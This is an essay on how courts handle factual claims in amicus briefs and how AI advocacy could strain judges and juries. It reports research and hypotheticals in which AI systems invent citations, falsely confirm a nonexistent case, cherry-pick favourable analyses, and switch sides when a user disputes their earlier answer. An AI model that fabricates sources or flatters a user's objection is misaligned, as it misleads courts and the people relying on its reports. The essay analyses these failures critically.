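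The Court received six of these briefs in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, and 147 in the 2015 same-sex marriage case. By 2021 it was receiving more than 800 a term. The National Law Journal reported in 2023 that a case with more than 100 no longer surprised Anthony Franze, a lawyer who studies the briefs.

Once a justice cites a brief for a fact, other judges can cite the justice's opinion for it. In an abortion case involving teenagers, the American Psychological Association filed a brief on adolescent development. Justice Antonin Scalia later cited the brief in a dissent about the death penalty for juveniles, and Wisconsin's highest court then cited his dissent when it upheld a young offender's punishment.

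### What Larsen counted

*The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (Larsen, 2014) examines every citation to an amicus brief in five years of Supreme Court decisions. Larsen counted a citation as factual if it supported a claim that could in theory be proved false. She then searched the parties' briefs for the amicus's name and key words from the claim to see whether either side had disputed it. She did the same for the next five years in an unpublished memorandum (Larsen, 2019).

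| | 2008 to 2013 | October 2013 to December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 417 | 383 |
| Citations to amicus briefs | 606 | 548 |
| Factual citations | 124 (20%) | 277 (51%) |
| Factual citations in majority opinions | 75 | 144 |
| Factual citations with the brief as the only authority | 76 (61%) | 175 (63%) |
| Factual claims that a party disputed | 35 (28%) | about 19 (7%) |

The Supreme Court's factual citations to amicus briefs rose from about 0.3 per decision in the first period to 0.7 in the later one. Only 15 of that later period's 277 factual citations came with evidence from the trial record. Justices of every political leaning cited briefs this way. Lower courts seldom do. In the first period, the highest courts of all fifty states together made only 56 factual citations to amicus briefs.

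The 2014 article's introduction puts the share of citations that rest on the brief alone at more than two-thirds, a figure Larsen repeated to Congress and a presidential commission in 2021, but her own count gives 61 percent. The memorandum's totals are 548 citations and 277 factual ones, but its breakdowns by justice and by type of opinion add up to 530 and 273. On either set of totals, about half the citations were factual. Larsen sorted the later citations herself, and separating fact from law is partly a matter of judgment, so the rise is more reliable than its exact size.

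The share of disputed claims is harder to interpret. The parties left 93 percent of these claims unchallenged, but that doesn't mean 93 percent were doubtful. A party may stay silent because a claim is true or unimportant, or because nobody noticed it. Justices may also prefer to cite facts that nobody disputes, and a law clerk may have checked some claims without the opinion mentioning it. Judging the quality of the checking requires tracing individual claims to their origin, which Larsen did for a handful.

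### Two claims traced to their source

Supap Kirtsaeng, a Thai student in the United States, sold textbooks that friends and family had bought cheaply in Thailand. The owner of a lawfully made copy can normally resell it without the copyright holder's permission, and the Court had to decide whether this rule covered copies made abroad. The number of foreign books in libraries mattered because it showed how much a ruling for the publisher might disrupt.

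Justice Stephen Breyer cited the American Library Association's brief for the number. The brief cited a June 2010 post on *Metalogue*, a blog about library cataloguing. The post's author, Ed O'Neill, worked for OCLC, a worldwide library cooperative. He wrote that somebody had recently asked OCLC for an estimate, but didn't say who. A trial court had ruled in the *Kirtsaeng* lawsuit less than a year before the post. Larsen suspects that the person who asked had litigation in mind, though she accepts that the timing could be a coincidence. The blog's next post announced that updates would stop.

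O'Neill was well placed to make an estimate, and his may be about right. But the association's lawyers had described "an estimated 200 million copies", and the opinion said "at least 200 million books", which turned an estimate that could have been too high into a minimum. A cross-examiner would have asked O'Neill how he counted and how far off he might be.

The other claim is from *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), which concerned a state judge who refused to withdraw from a case although one side had spent $3 million supporting his election. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, gave examples of elections where such spending had hurt the candidate. He cited a brief from the Conference of Chief Justices, which supported neither party. The brief relied on a law review article, which relied on an e-mail from a state judge that the article's author kept in his own files. Anyone who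 doubted the claim would have had to ask the author for the e-mail. Because Roberts was in the minority, no rule of law depended on the claim.

In a third case, about background checks on NASA contractors, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that millions of private employers use similar checks. He cited a trade association's brief whose lawyers claimed, without giving a source, that 88 percent of companies use them. Larsen points to a survey with a lower figure, but it covered only criminal background checks, so it doesn't show that 88 percent was wrong.

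### When the claim is disputed or false

In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court upheld a federal ban on a method of abortion. Justice Anthony Kennedy admitted he could find no reliable data on how many women regret an abortion, but wrote that severe depression can follow. He cited a brief based partly on the work of David Reardon, an anti-abortion campaigner who trained as an electrical engineer and held a doctorate from an unaccredited school. The American Psychological Association and the American Medical Association reject Reardon's conclusions. The brief also included statements from 180 women, which an advocacy group collected through an online form. Congress had not given women's regret as a reason for the ban.

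The clearest error came from the government in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), where the Court had to decide whether deporting someone while his appeal is pending does him irreparable harm. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, told the justices that officials had a policy and practice of helping people return if they won. Chief Justice Roberts relied on this claim in the majority opinion. It surprised immigration lawyers whose clients had won and still could not get back. They sued for the records, and after a judge ordered the government to hand over internal e-mails, the Solicitor General's office wrote to the Supreme Court conceding that the government had no such consistent practice. By then, lower courts had changed their rulings to follow *Nken*.

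The error in *Nken* came from the government, which was a party rather than an amicus, but Larsen uses the case to show that even the lawyers the justices trust most can get facts wrong. Correcting it took a separate lawsuit by people whose clients were affected, and nobody has a similar reason to investigate an estimate of library books.

### The defence of amicus briefs

The justices make rules for everyone, and the two parties in a case may not know or care how a rule will affect others. Breyer said that amicus briefs help make judges "not experts but educated lay persons". Many of the facts in these briefs are also mundane. In the 2017–18 term, justices used them to find the number of people who tell the Postal Service when they move and the number who had internet access in 1992, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018). Without the briefs, the justices would probably search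 for such facts themselves, and the parties would have even less chance to respond.

Defenders also argue that opposing amici will correct mistakes. In Larsen's first study, other amici disputed only 33 of the 124 factual claims (27 percent), slightly fewer than the parties did.

A better argument is that the justices are selective about which briefs they cite. In the 2019–20 term, they cited 76 of 768 briefs from outside the federal government, or 10 percent, compared with 15 of 24 from the Solicitor General, according to the National Law Journal (2020). In one anonymous survey, 88 percent of law clerks said they paid careful attention to amicus briefs by renowned lawyers. Those lawyers appear before the Court often and have reputations to protect, and none of the troubling examples in Larsen's article came from them. However, *The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins 2016) describes how the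 same specialists recruit the groups that file and coordinate what they say. Concern for their reputations may discourage these lawyers from making false claims, but it doesn't stop them from presenting only the facts that favor their side.

Clerks who rely on names are using the cues that jurors use with experts, and these cues can mislead. The American Academy of Pediatrics supports adoption by same-sex couples. The American College of Pediatricians is a conservative group founded to oppose it, but a clerk couldn't tell this from its name. Academic signatures don't guarantee neutrality either. Legalytics, a newsletter that studied 103 scholars' briefs cited in the 2015 to 2024 terms, warns of "motivated reasoning dressed in academic garb". Some experts are open about their aims. Scott (2026), in *Public Health is Losing in Court*, presents amicus briefs as one way for public health to fight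 back.

Even a professional association's brief may not represent the views of its field. When women sued Walmart for sex discrimination, the American Sociological Association filed a brief supporting the methods of the women's expert, a former president of the association. Other scholars, including one who had helped invent the method he used, said he had misapplied it.

Unverified facts in briefs would not affect votes if the justices decided first and looked for facts afterwards. Larsen judged that 97 of the 124 factual citations in her first study helped to answer a question that the justice had to resolve. The strictest of her three readers counted 75, still a majority. But a justice can cite a fact on a decisive question without having been persuaded by it, so neither count shows that the briefs changed any votes.

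### What cheap studies and briefs would change

Interested groups were producing evidence for the Court long before AI. In November 1992, the Court agreed to review a $10 million punitive damages award against an oil and gas company. That same month, the Washington Legal Foundation published a study claiming that such awards had exploded. Texaco, which had been ordered to pay the largest such award ever, had financed the study, and three of its employees had helped write it. The foundation then cited the study in its amicus brief to the Court. Two scholars who examined the study thought it deserved little or no weight.

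The cost of a study like Texaco's limited how many groups could produce one, but AI makes both the study and the brief cheap. Suppose an association of plaintiffs' lawyers wants to link a harmless solvent to cancer, and each analysis of public health data has a 5 percent chance of showing a link by luck. If the association's AI system runs 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one shows a link is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 100 analyses, it is over 99 percent. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chances would be lower. But the association could cite only an analysis that showed a link, and every number in it would be accurate. Asking to see the data would not reveal this selection unless the association also had to disclose the analyses it left out.

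Most of the documented AI failures of 2026 are cruder. Courts keep finding invented citations in ordinary filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions Noting Fake Cites* (2026) reports that six courts noted fake citations or quotations on a single Friday in March. The case closest to Larsen's concerns is a ruling against the US health department over studies cited in its invitations to apply for grants, which Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reported in September. The invitations were not amicus briefs, but the Solicitor General gets many facts from government departments, and justices cite the Solicitor General's amicus briefs far more often than anyone else's.

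Invented sources in amicus briefs may be less likely to be discovered than those in ordinary filings, where an opponent has a strong reason to look up each case. Parties disputed about 7 percent of the factual claims that justices took from amicus briefs between 2013 and 2018. AI could help parties dispute more claims by tracing them to their sources, but their responses would still have to fit within the same word limits.

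More briefs would also make the justices more tempted to take shortcuts. Larsen (2021), in *Opening Statement of Professor Allison Orr Larsen*, told senators that appeals courts have limited staff and time and are not designed to find facts. She expects justices with too much to read to choose facts that confirm what they already believe. An AI system that had studied a justice's opinions could help a group supply such facts.

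### Proposed reforms

Larsen doesn't want to abolish amicus briefs. Most of her proposals borrow from the rules for expert witnesses and government agencies, and they would deal with different parts of the problem:

| Proposal | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let each party approve only one or two factual briefs | Give the other side time to answer them | Keeps out experts whom neither party likes |
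| Require public data, an explanation of methods and disclosure of who paid for a study | Expose private e-mails and commissioned research | Somebody still has to read the disclosures |
| Let parties send a short letter about unreliable facts | Free them from using up their word limit | Hard to do for 147 briefs |
| Make groups choose between giving facts and arguing law | Discourage advocates from posing as experts | They can still choose facts that suit their side |
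| Announce the factual questions when accepting a case | Give specialists time to take part | Justices may not know which facts will matter |
| Require opinions to answer serious contrary evidence | Make it harder to ignore the other side | Works only if somebody has filed that evidence |

A rule requiring public sources would have kept out the e-mail in *Caperton* but not O'Neill's estimate, which was on a public blog. An explanation of his method would have been more useful in that case. The Court could also appoint a neutral specialist to sort the factual claims before the justices read them, which Larsen suggests as part of announcing the questions. Appointing a specialist would come closest to the gatekeeping the Court requires of trial judges.

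Larsen's proposal to limit the number of factual amicus briefs relied on a rule that groups needed the parties' consent to file, which the parties almost always gave. The Court abolished that rule in January 2023, so groups no longer need consent. The Court already required groups to disclose whether a party's lawyer had written or paid for a brief, and to name any outside contributors who had helped pay for it. When Larsen testified in June 2021, it did not require them to disclose who had paid for the studies they cited.

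## Aids that help a tribunal keep up

Several of Larsen's proposals would make the claims in Supreme Court briefs easier to check. Trial courts have aids with the same purpose, each countering a different advantage that AI could give an advocate. Page and time limits reduce volume. Tutorials and neutral experts help with difficult arguments. Limits on research into jurors make tailoring harder, and disclosure rules address polished presentation. An aid against one advantage may do nothing about another. If a judge cuts Halden Chemical's nine hundred criticisms to ten, but one of the ten is the objection about smoking that nobody can follow, the jury still can't judge that objection any better.

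### What a length limit saves

The time it takes to check an advocate is the number of claims multiplied by the time each claim needs. In the British policy chats, an AI system made about 37 checkable claims in 14 minutes. At ten minutes a claim, checking them all would take just over six hours. A court can allow fewer claims, or it can shorten each check by making the advocate cite the exact page that supports each claim. The length-limited AI systems, which lost their lead over the debaters, averaged 12 claims. At three minutes a claim, checking those would take 36 minutes. The ten-minute and three-minute figures are illustrative.

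| Rule | Claims | Minutes to check each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 10 | 6 hours 10 minutes |
| Exact page for every claim | 37 | 3 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Length limit | 12 | 10 | 2 hours |
| Both | 12 | 3 | 36 minutes |

Federal appeals courts already limit each side's main brief, normally to 13,000 words, and some trial judges give each side a fixed number of hours. But the AI systems in the chats packed their claims more tightly when their messages had to be short, so a judge who wants to spend less time checking claims would do better to limit the number of points. Equal limits can also be unfair, because Halden can make an accusation in one sentence that Ruth Dale needs a page to answer.

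A duty to cite sources speeds up only the checks that a tribunal can complete by reading the cited page. From the page, the tribunal may be able to confirm that a study had 400 patients, but not whether 400 was enough.

Courts could also check a sample. If 4 of the 37 claims are false, a law clerk who spends two hours checking 12 at random has an 81 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. If a single false claim let the judge reject the whole filing, the advocate would have a strong reason to verify all 37. Sampling would not catch a set of true claims chosen to mislead.

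### Notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

Jurors can't look up an advocate's sources, so they need help inside the courtroom. The Delaware bank robbery experiment, in which jurors heard two experts disagree about mitochondrial DNA, mainly tested such help. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, describe dividing the 60 mock juries into six groups of ten. One group had no aids, and the other five could take notes. Of those five, one had no other aid. Another could send written questions to the experts, which DNA specialists answered by telephone. A third had a checklist that broke the DNA dispute into yes-or-no steps, and a fourth had a notebook with both experts' slides, a glossary and a list of witnesses. The fifth had all of these aids.

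| Aids | Average score before deliberation (out of 8) | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

Jurors with every aid finished about a third of a question ahead of those with none, but none of the five groups with aids did reliably better than the group without them. The groups with a checklist, a notebook or everything beat the group that had only notes, but that group was easier to beat because its score had slipped during deliberation. Across all the juries, those with notebooks did better than those without, by a margin that chance would produce about four times in a hundred. The checklist's advantage narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and note-taking and questions made no measurable difference.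 Dann and colleagues conclude that the effect of these reforms on understanding may be modest, which is a fair reading of four kinds of analysis that gave different answers.

Nine in ten jurors with notebooks called them at least somewhat helpful, and 69 percent of jurors with checklists said the same of the checklists. However, only 7 of the 20 juries with checklists mentioned them while deliberating, and the two that tried to work through the steps gave up about halfway. Jurors' approval of an aid is therefore a poor measure of whether it works.

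Only 22 percent of the jurors who could ask questions did so, and those with more background in mathematics and science were more likely to ask. Some of the others may not have understood enough to know what to ask. Checklists and notebooks don't rely as much on jurors' own initiative, which may be why they seemed to help more. But whoever writes a checklist can influence which side jurors favour. Asking whether Ruth's expert corrected for smoking leads them towards her side, while asking whether the correction introduced a bias leads them towards Halden's.

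The experiment probably understates how much these aids could help in a long trial. It took about three hours, so jurors had little to forget, and notes may matter more after three weeks. It also tested one difficult dispute rather than a flood of claims.

Studies of real trials provide more evidence on whether jurors' questions cause trouble than on whether they improve understanding. Dann and colleagues review several of these studies. Nicole Mott analysed 2,271 questions from 164 trials, about seven in a typical trial, and found that jurors mostly wanted earlier testimony clarified. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod studied 160 trials in 33 states and found no sign that questions turned jurors into advocates. Jurors who could ask questions also felt somewhat better informed. In a Colorado pilot, 90 percent of prosecutors but only 30 percent of defence lawyers favoured letting jurors ask questions.

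### Neutral experts and specialist courts

When an argument is too difficult for the tribunal, a judge can appoint a neutral expert to help. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gives federal judges this power and lets both sides question the expert. In the 1990s, many women claimed that silicone breast implants had given them immune system diseases. Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing the federal lawsuits, appointed four scientists in 1996 to review the research. Two years later, they reported that it did not establish a link.

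Judges seldom use this power. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about one federal judge in five had ever appointed an expert. Judges who had done so reported that the outcome nearly always matched the expert's view. That is reassuring if the expert was right, but it means choosing the expert can come close to deciding the case. In a divided field, every qualified person may already have taken a side, and jurors may give the court's appointment more weight than any degree.

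A tutorial is a cheaper aid. Judges in patent cases often have each side explain the technology before arguing about it. This teaches the judge the vocabulary and basic ideas, though each side has an interest in explaining the technology in a way that helps its case.

Another method is to keep the parties' own experts but have them testify together. Australian judges developed the practice, and English civil courts have had rules for it since 2013. The experts usually meet first and list what they agree on, then answer the judge's questions side by side. Ruth's and Halden's epidemiologists would each have to say, in front of the other, how much of the extra risk remained after the other's correction for smoking. The judge would hear the reply at once, instead of days later through a lawyer's questions. Support for the practice comes mainly from judges and experts who have used it, not from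 tests of whether it makes decisions more accurate. It may favour the more assertive expert.

Specialist courts let the same people decide one kind of dispute for long enough to learn the subject. England has a Patents Court, and nearly all American patent appeals go to a single court. The nearest example to Ruth's case is the American vaccine injury programme, in which officials called special masters decide, without a jury, whether a vaccine harmed someone. In 2009, in line with the scientific consensus, they rejected three test cases that blamed vaccines for autism. But a specialist court takes the decision from a jury, and it depends on the same subject coming up repeatedly, while few judges will see more than one case about Halden's solvent.

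### Limits on research, and disclosure

Advocates need to know about their listeners to tailor arguments to them, so a court can try to limit what advocates learn. Before a copyright trial between Oracle and Google in 2016, Judge William Alsup asked the lawyers to agree not to research jurors online, concerned that a lawyer who knew a juror's favourite book could build a personal appeal around it. Such agreements are hard to enforce, because nobody in court can tell whether a lawyer's comparison came from a juror's profile. Judges' published opinions are even harder to keep from an advocate. In 2019 France instead made it a crime to use the names of judges in published decisions to analyse or predict how they decide.

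Disclosing AI use does little to counter persuasive presentation. Illinois judge Sarah Smith requires lawyers to tell their opponents when they have used AI to answer written questions, summarise client records or generate evidence, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. Opponents then know where to look for mistakes, but jurors would learn very little from an AI label on a closing argument if lawyers with sound and unsound cases use AI equally often. Jurors would learn more from hearing which parts a named person had checked, and how.

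### AI judges and skilled advocates

An AI assistant could check 37 claims in minutes, so it is the obvious aid against an AI advocate. Judges might also ask it which side has the better argument, but its answer is useful only if a skilled advocate can't sway it too easily. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using AI systems as both advocates and judges.

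The researchers took 15 real appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A split suggests that competent lawyers can disagree about the answer. Four AI models of differing skill (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case, 1,200 in all. Twenty AI judges, some of which were the same model using different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side and named a winner. They ran 24,000 of these contests and assigned the advocates to sides at random.

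Random assignment meant that each advocate should have won half its contests if only the cases mattered. The researchers therefore measured persuadability by how far the results departed from half:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of contests between them. An advocate that won 75 contests out of 100 would give a score of 0.25. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time on average. In the most unequal pairing, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent.

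A model can be hard to persuade without judging independently. GPT-5 nano, set to minimal reasoning, was among the hardest to persuade, but it changed its answer 58 percent of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the parties. A judge that chooses almost at random can't be persuaded by a better argument. The larger commercial models seemed to form their own views, but even the most stable, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer in 11 percent of the reversed contests.

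An assistant's answer also depends on how a person asks. When the researchers gave one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 an argument against its earlier decision without mentioning that decision, it switched sides 11 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when they presented the same argument as a reply to its earlier answer. A judge who disputes an assistant's advice may therefore get agreement instead of a second opinion.

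Being swayed by an advocate is less of a problem if the advocate has made a better legal point. To separate content from rhetoric, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had made. If the strong advocates were winning because they found better points, the summary should have helped the weak ones catch up. It helped slightly. In all eight tests of a model against itself, the version with the summary won more often, but only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. The AI judges were also usually easier to sway in American cases than in Irish ones. The models probably know more American law, so this may mean they were responding to legal substance, but five cases per country is a small sample.

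Two law graduates, asked to choose the more persuasive of two arguments for the same side, agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although it consistently did worst with the AI judges. Qwen models favoured the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. People in the policy chats were generally more persuaded by more claims.

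These AI judges had a much simpler task than human ones. They read a summary and two short arguments, but asked no questions, heard no replies and had no colleagues to discuss the case with. The cases had no agreed answer, so the study can't show whether persuasion led to worse decisions. In *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026), the lead researcher points out that nobody knows whether human judges are easier or harder to persuade than AI ones, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

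The Philadelphia murder cases allow a very rough comparison. A side with an advantage equal to the skill gap between the two kinds of defence lawyer there would win 60 to 69 percent of otherwise even contests, about the same range as the AI judges' averages. But that gap also reflects investigation and plea bargaining, so it doesn't show which kind of judge is easier to persuade.

Human judges are an imperfect standard. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random. Using AI may replace some human biases with others. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige affected AI models' judgments less than people's, but that the models had a stronger tendency to judge victims as morally better people.

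### Assistants already in use

Researchers at Northwestern University and their collaborators sent a survey to 502 randomly chosen federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). The judges who replied may be more interested in AI than those who didn't. More than 60 percent of respondents had used an AI tool in their work, most commonly for legal research, but only 22.4 percent, about 25 judges, used one weekly or daily. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that one in three respondents allowed or encouraged AI in their chambers, while 20 percent banned it and nearly 18 percent discouraged it.

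The senior judges of England and Wales set out their approach to AI on 9 October 2026 in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which allows AI to support judges but not replace their decisions. AI must not determine the outcome of a case, and the responsible judge must verify and approve every output, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). A single steering group oversees new tools. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) describes pilots that include summarising documents and transcribing hearings.

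Quebec's courts are stricter. Their guidelines let judges use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, or to find information in specified sources. Judges may not use it to assess evidence, weigh credibility or draft the reasons for a decision, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. Smith's order in Illinois also applies to herself. She discloses that she uses CoCounsel, a legal research tool, to organise complex cases and look for weaknesses in rulings, but says she never delegates a decision to it.

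Private arbitration has gone furthest in adopting such aids. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitration service in 2026, and Suttle quotes the association's technology chief as saying the idea is "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the result.

### When help becomes handing over the decision

In a South African case, Judge Ingrid Opperman distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a "decision-maker or verifier of last instance", according to ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. A judge who relies on AI for verification can hand over a decision while still writing the judgment. When another South African judge, E. Bezuidenhout, tested ChatGPT on a citation from a lawyer's filing, it wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant.

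Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, described a safer use in 2023. He had ChatGPT write part of a judgment on a point where he already knew the answer and could tell whether the text was acceptable. By that standard, an assistant can save a judge time but can't help with an argument the judge can't evaluate. If Halden's objection depends on statistics the judge never learned, the judge can only approve the assistant's opinion of it without verifying it, whatever the rules require.

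The most useful help therefore gives the judge something to confirm. If an assistant finds the page where a study counted the same patients twice, the judge can check the error directly. If it reports that Halden's expert is right, its conclusion replaces the judge's own check. Summaries fall between the two. An assistant that reduces 900 criticisms to ten leaves out 890 as unimportant, so the judge would need to check a sample of those as well.

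The parties can't question an AI assistant either. Both sides can cross-examine a neutral expert appointed under Rule 706, but an AI-written note in the judge's chambers may influence the ruling without either side seeing it. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal scholar Peter Cane, who says a fair hearing includes the right to a decision based only on material that the parties could answer. Judges could respect that right by sending the note to both sides and inviting corrections. The drawback is that lawyers would learn which arguments the assistant rates highly, though they could already test their briefs on the same model.

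A judge who asks an AI assistant to weigh the arguments should at least ask twice, reversing the order of the parties the second time, and disregard the advice if the answer changes. The most stable system in Suttle and Lillis's test would have changed its answer about one time in nine.

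## Whether a verdict is legitimate if the tribunal could not follow the argument

A judge who follows an AI assistant's advice on statistics she never learned may still reach the right result, and so may a jury that believes the better epidemiologist only because of her manner. Whether the losing side should accept such a decision depends on what makes a verdict legitimate, that is, what gives people good reason to treat it as binding even when they disagree with it.

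A verdict may deserve that respect because the procedure behind it usually finds the right answer (accuracy), because the tribunal decided for reasons it grasped (understanding), or because the public and the losing party are willing to live with it (acceptance). In most trials nobody has to choose between these grounds. Superhuman advocacy can break one and leave the others standing, as in these possible endings to Ruth Dale's lawsuit against Halden Chemical:

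| What happens | Right answer? | Did the jury understand? | Do people accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors can't follow the dispute about smoking and believe the expert with the better credentials, who is right | Yes | No | Probably |
| Halden's system persuades them with a clear argument that contains a hidden mistake | No | They think so | Until someone finds the mistake |
| Jurors follow the dispute and decide correctly, and the public then learns that AI wrote the winning argument | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
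| Jurors admit they are lost and find for Halden because Ruth has the burden of proof, though the solvent did cause her cancer | No | Only the rule they applied | Lawyers would, but Ruth might not |

### Choosing between experts without their knowledge

In 1901, before he became a judge, Learned Hand complained that jurors must choose between experts whose knowledge they lack. He pointed out that English courts had once chosen jurors with experience of the subject or asked skilled people to advise the court. He thought the newer practice of letting each side call its own experts was an anomaly, and he wanted neutral experts to tell the jury which general truths applied. The legal scholar Michael Saks (2023) calls Hand's puzzle the "expert dilemma" and extends it to judges, who are supposed to separate sound testimony from unsound without knowing the field either. He describes relying on a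 witness's credibility instead as "more of an illusion than a solution".

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer made the puzzle an argument about legitimacy in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To settle the matter, twelve people who are not mathematicians hear from both groups and vote. Nobody who cared about the truth would trust the vote, yet Brewer thinks that trials with opposing scientists come disturbingly close to it.

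Brewer argues that choosing between rival scientists for a good reason requires understanding, in a sense he defines, what science aims at and how it works. Most judges and jurors lack that understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. Brewer calls a choice made that way epistemically arbitrary, meaning that the chooser has no real justification for believing one expert over the other. A verdict that depends on such a choice is often arbitrary too. He argues that legal systems are already committed to a norm against arbitrary decisions of this kind, which he calls "intellectual due process", and that their failure to meet it will increasingly threaten the legitimacy of their verdicts. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly when it held that due process could override the right to a jury. Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, applied Brewer's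 phrase to judges, many of whom she thinks ignore the science when they rule on expert evidence.

One reply is that people rationally defer to experts every day. Almost everyone who believes that Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem believes it because mathematicians now agree that he did, and that is an excellent reason. Even when doctors disagree, a patient who knows nothing about surgery can ask a third doctor, find out how each surgeon's past patients fared, and consider who profits from the operation.

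The reply is right that relying on cues need not be arbitrary, since a doctorate is some evidence of a sound opinion. But the patient's method works because she can look for more opinions, and jurors are not allowed to do their own research. The comparison with the patient is a good argument for telling jurors how opinion in the field is divided, as Hand's neutral experts could have done, but it does little to justify verdicts reached without that information.

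Many verdicts that have nothing to do with AI are also illegitimate by Brewer's standard, as he accepts. AI advocacy would extend his problem beyond scientific testimony. A juror who can't evaluate an epidemiologist's testimony can usually follow the lawyer's closing argument about it, but that could change if an AI wrote the closing argument.

### Verdicts as statements about what happened

In *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985), the law professor Charles Nesson argued that courts need verdicts the public can accept as statements about what happened, not merely about what the evidence showed. Other companies would take "Halden's solvent gave Ruth Dale cancer" as a warning not to leak solvents, but they would learn mostly about proof from "The evidence made it 60 percent likely."

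In Nesson's best-known example, 25 prisoners are in a prison yard when 24 of them join in murdering a guard and the other hides in a shed. Prosecutors charge one of the 25 and know nothing else about him. The chance that he is guilty is 96 percent, which may be higher than in many trials that end in conviction, but most people are reluctant to let a jury convict him. Nesson thinks the public could see such a verdict only as a bet that he is guilty.

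Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, asks why people would be less reluctant to convict a prisoner on an eyewitness identification than on statistics alone, if the chance of guilt were 96 percent in both cases. He rejects five moral explanations and concludes that the number only makes the risk of error harder to ignore. He calls the reluctance "squeamishness", an aversion "not to dirty work itself, but to knowing too much about it".

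Shaviro's argument is stronger in civil cases, where errors in either direction count equally. Suppose a bus injures someone, and the only evidence of who owned the bus gives an 80 percent chance that it was the Blue Bus company. Under the rule Shaviro criticises, the injured person loses. In 100 such lawsuits, the rule would produce about 80 wrong verdicts, while finding the company liable every time would produce about 20. In these cases, courts that follow the rule choose acceptability over accuracy.

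An AI advocate would be very good at making jurors overlook the risk of error. Ruth's evidence is a ratio between two groups of people, and a skilled system could turn it into an account of one woman's illness so vivid that no juror thinks about the other 40 percent. The verdict would be better by Nesson's standard, since everyone could accept it as a statement of fact, but by Shaviro's it would make the old fault worse. That acceptance would also last only until someone re-examined the case, and the technology that writes a persuasive closing argument could also let a journalist check an old trial transcript for mistakes in an afternoon.

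In *Not Guilty*, the philosopher Larry Laudan (2016) complains that the public can't tell from an acquittal whether the accused probably committed the crime, so an innocent person leaves court with a damaged reputation. He would have juries choose between guilty, guilt not proven, and innocent. A civil verdict for Halden is ambiguous in the same way. If the jurors got lost in a hundred-step argument and applied the burden of proof, the verdict would mean only that Ruth hadn't proved her case, but her neighbours might well conclude that the solvent was safe.

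### Feeling fairly treated

People who lose in court judge the court by its procedure as well as the result. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, he found that a chance to explain themselves, a neutral decision-maker and respectful treatment affected their view of the law's legitimacy more than winning did.

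This is reassuring about human courts, but it makes acceptance of a verdict a poor sign that the tribunal understood the arguments. Ruth could testify, hear her lawyer speak for hours, be treated courteously by the judge and go home feeling that the jury had heard her, although no juror had followed the evidence that decided the case. In a laboratory experiment that Allan Lind and colleagues published in 1990, people thought a procedure fairer if they could voice their opinion, even after the decision had been made. Fuller's idea of adjudication also requires somebody to attend to the parties' arguments, and a party can't easily tell whether the tribunal did so or was merely polite.

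The rule against hearsay generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone said outside court as proof that it is true. Lawyers have defended the rule on all three grounds, or something close to them. According to Sevier's *Testing Tribe's Triangle*, policymakers have wavered between treating it as a protection for accuracy and as a matter of procedural justice. Nesson thought it helped keep verdicts stable, since an absent speaker might otherwise turn up later and contradict them. *Evidence Based Hearsay* (2023) argues that the rule underestimates how well jurors analyse hearsay, and that its accuracy rationale doesn't match what the public thinks the rule is for. The article would instead justify the rule by the dignity of facing the person whose words are used against you. By that reasoning, Ruth has a complaint if she loses to an argument that nobody in the courtroom can explain or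 defend, even if the argument was correct.

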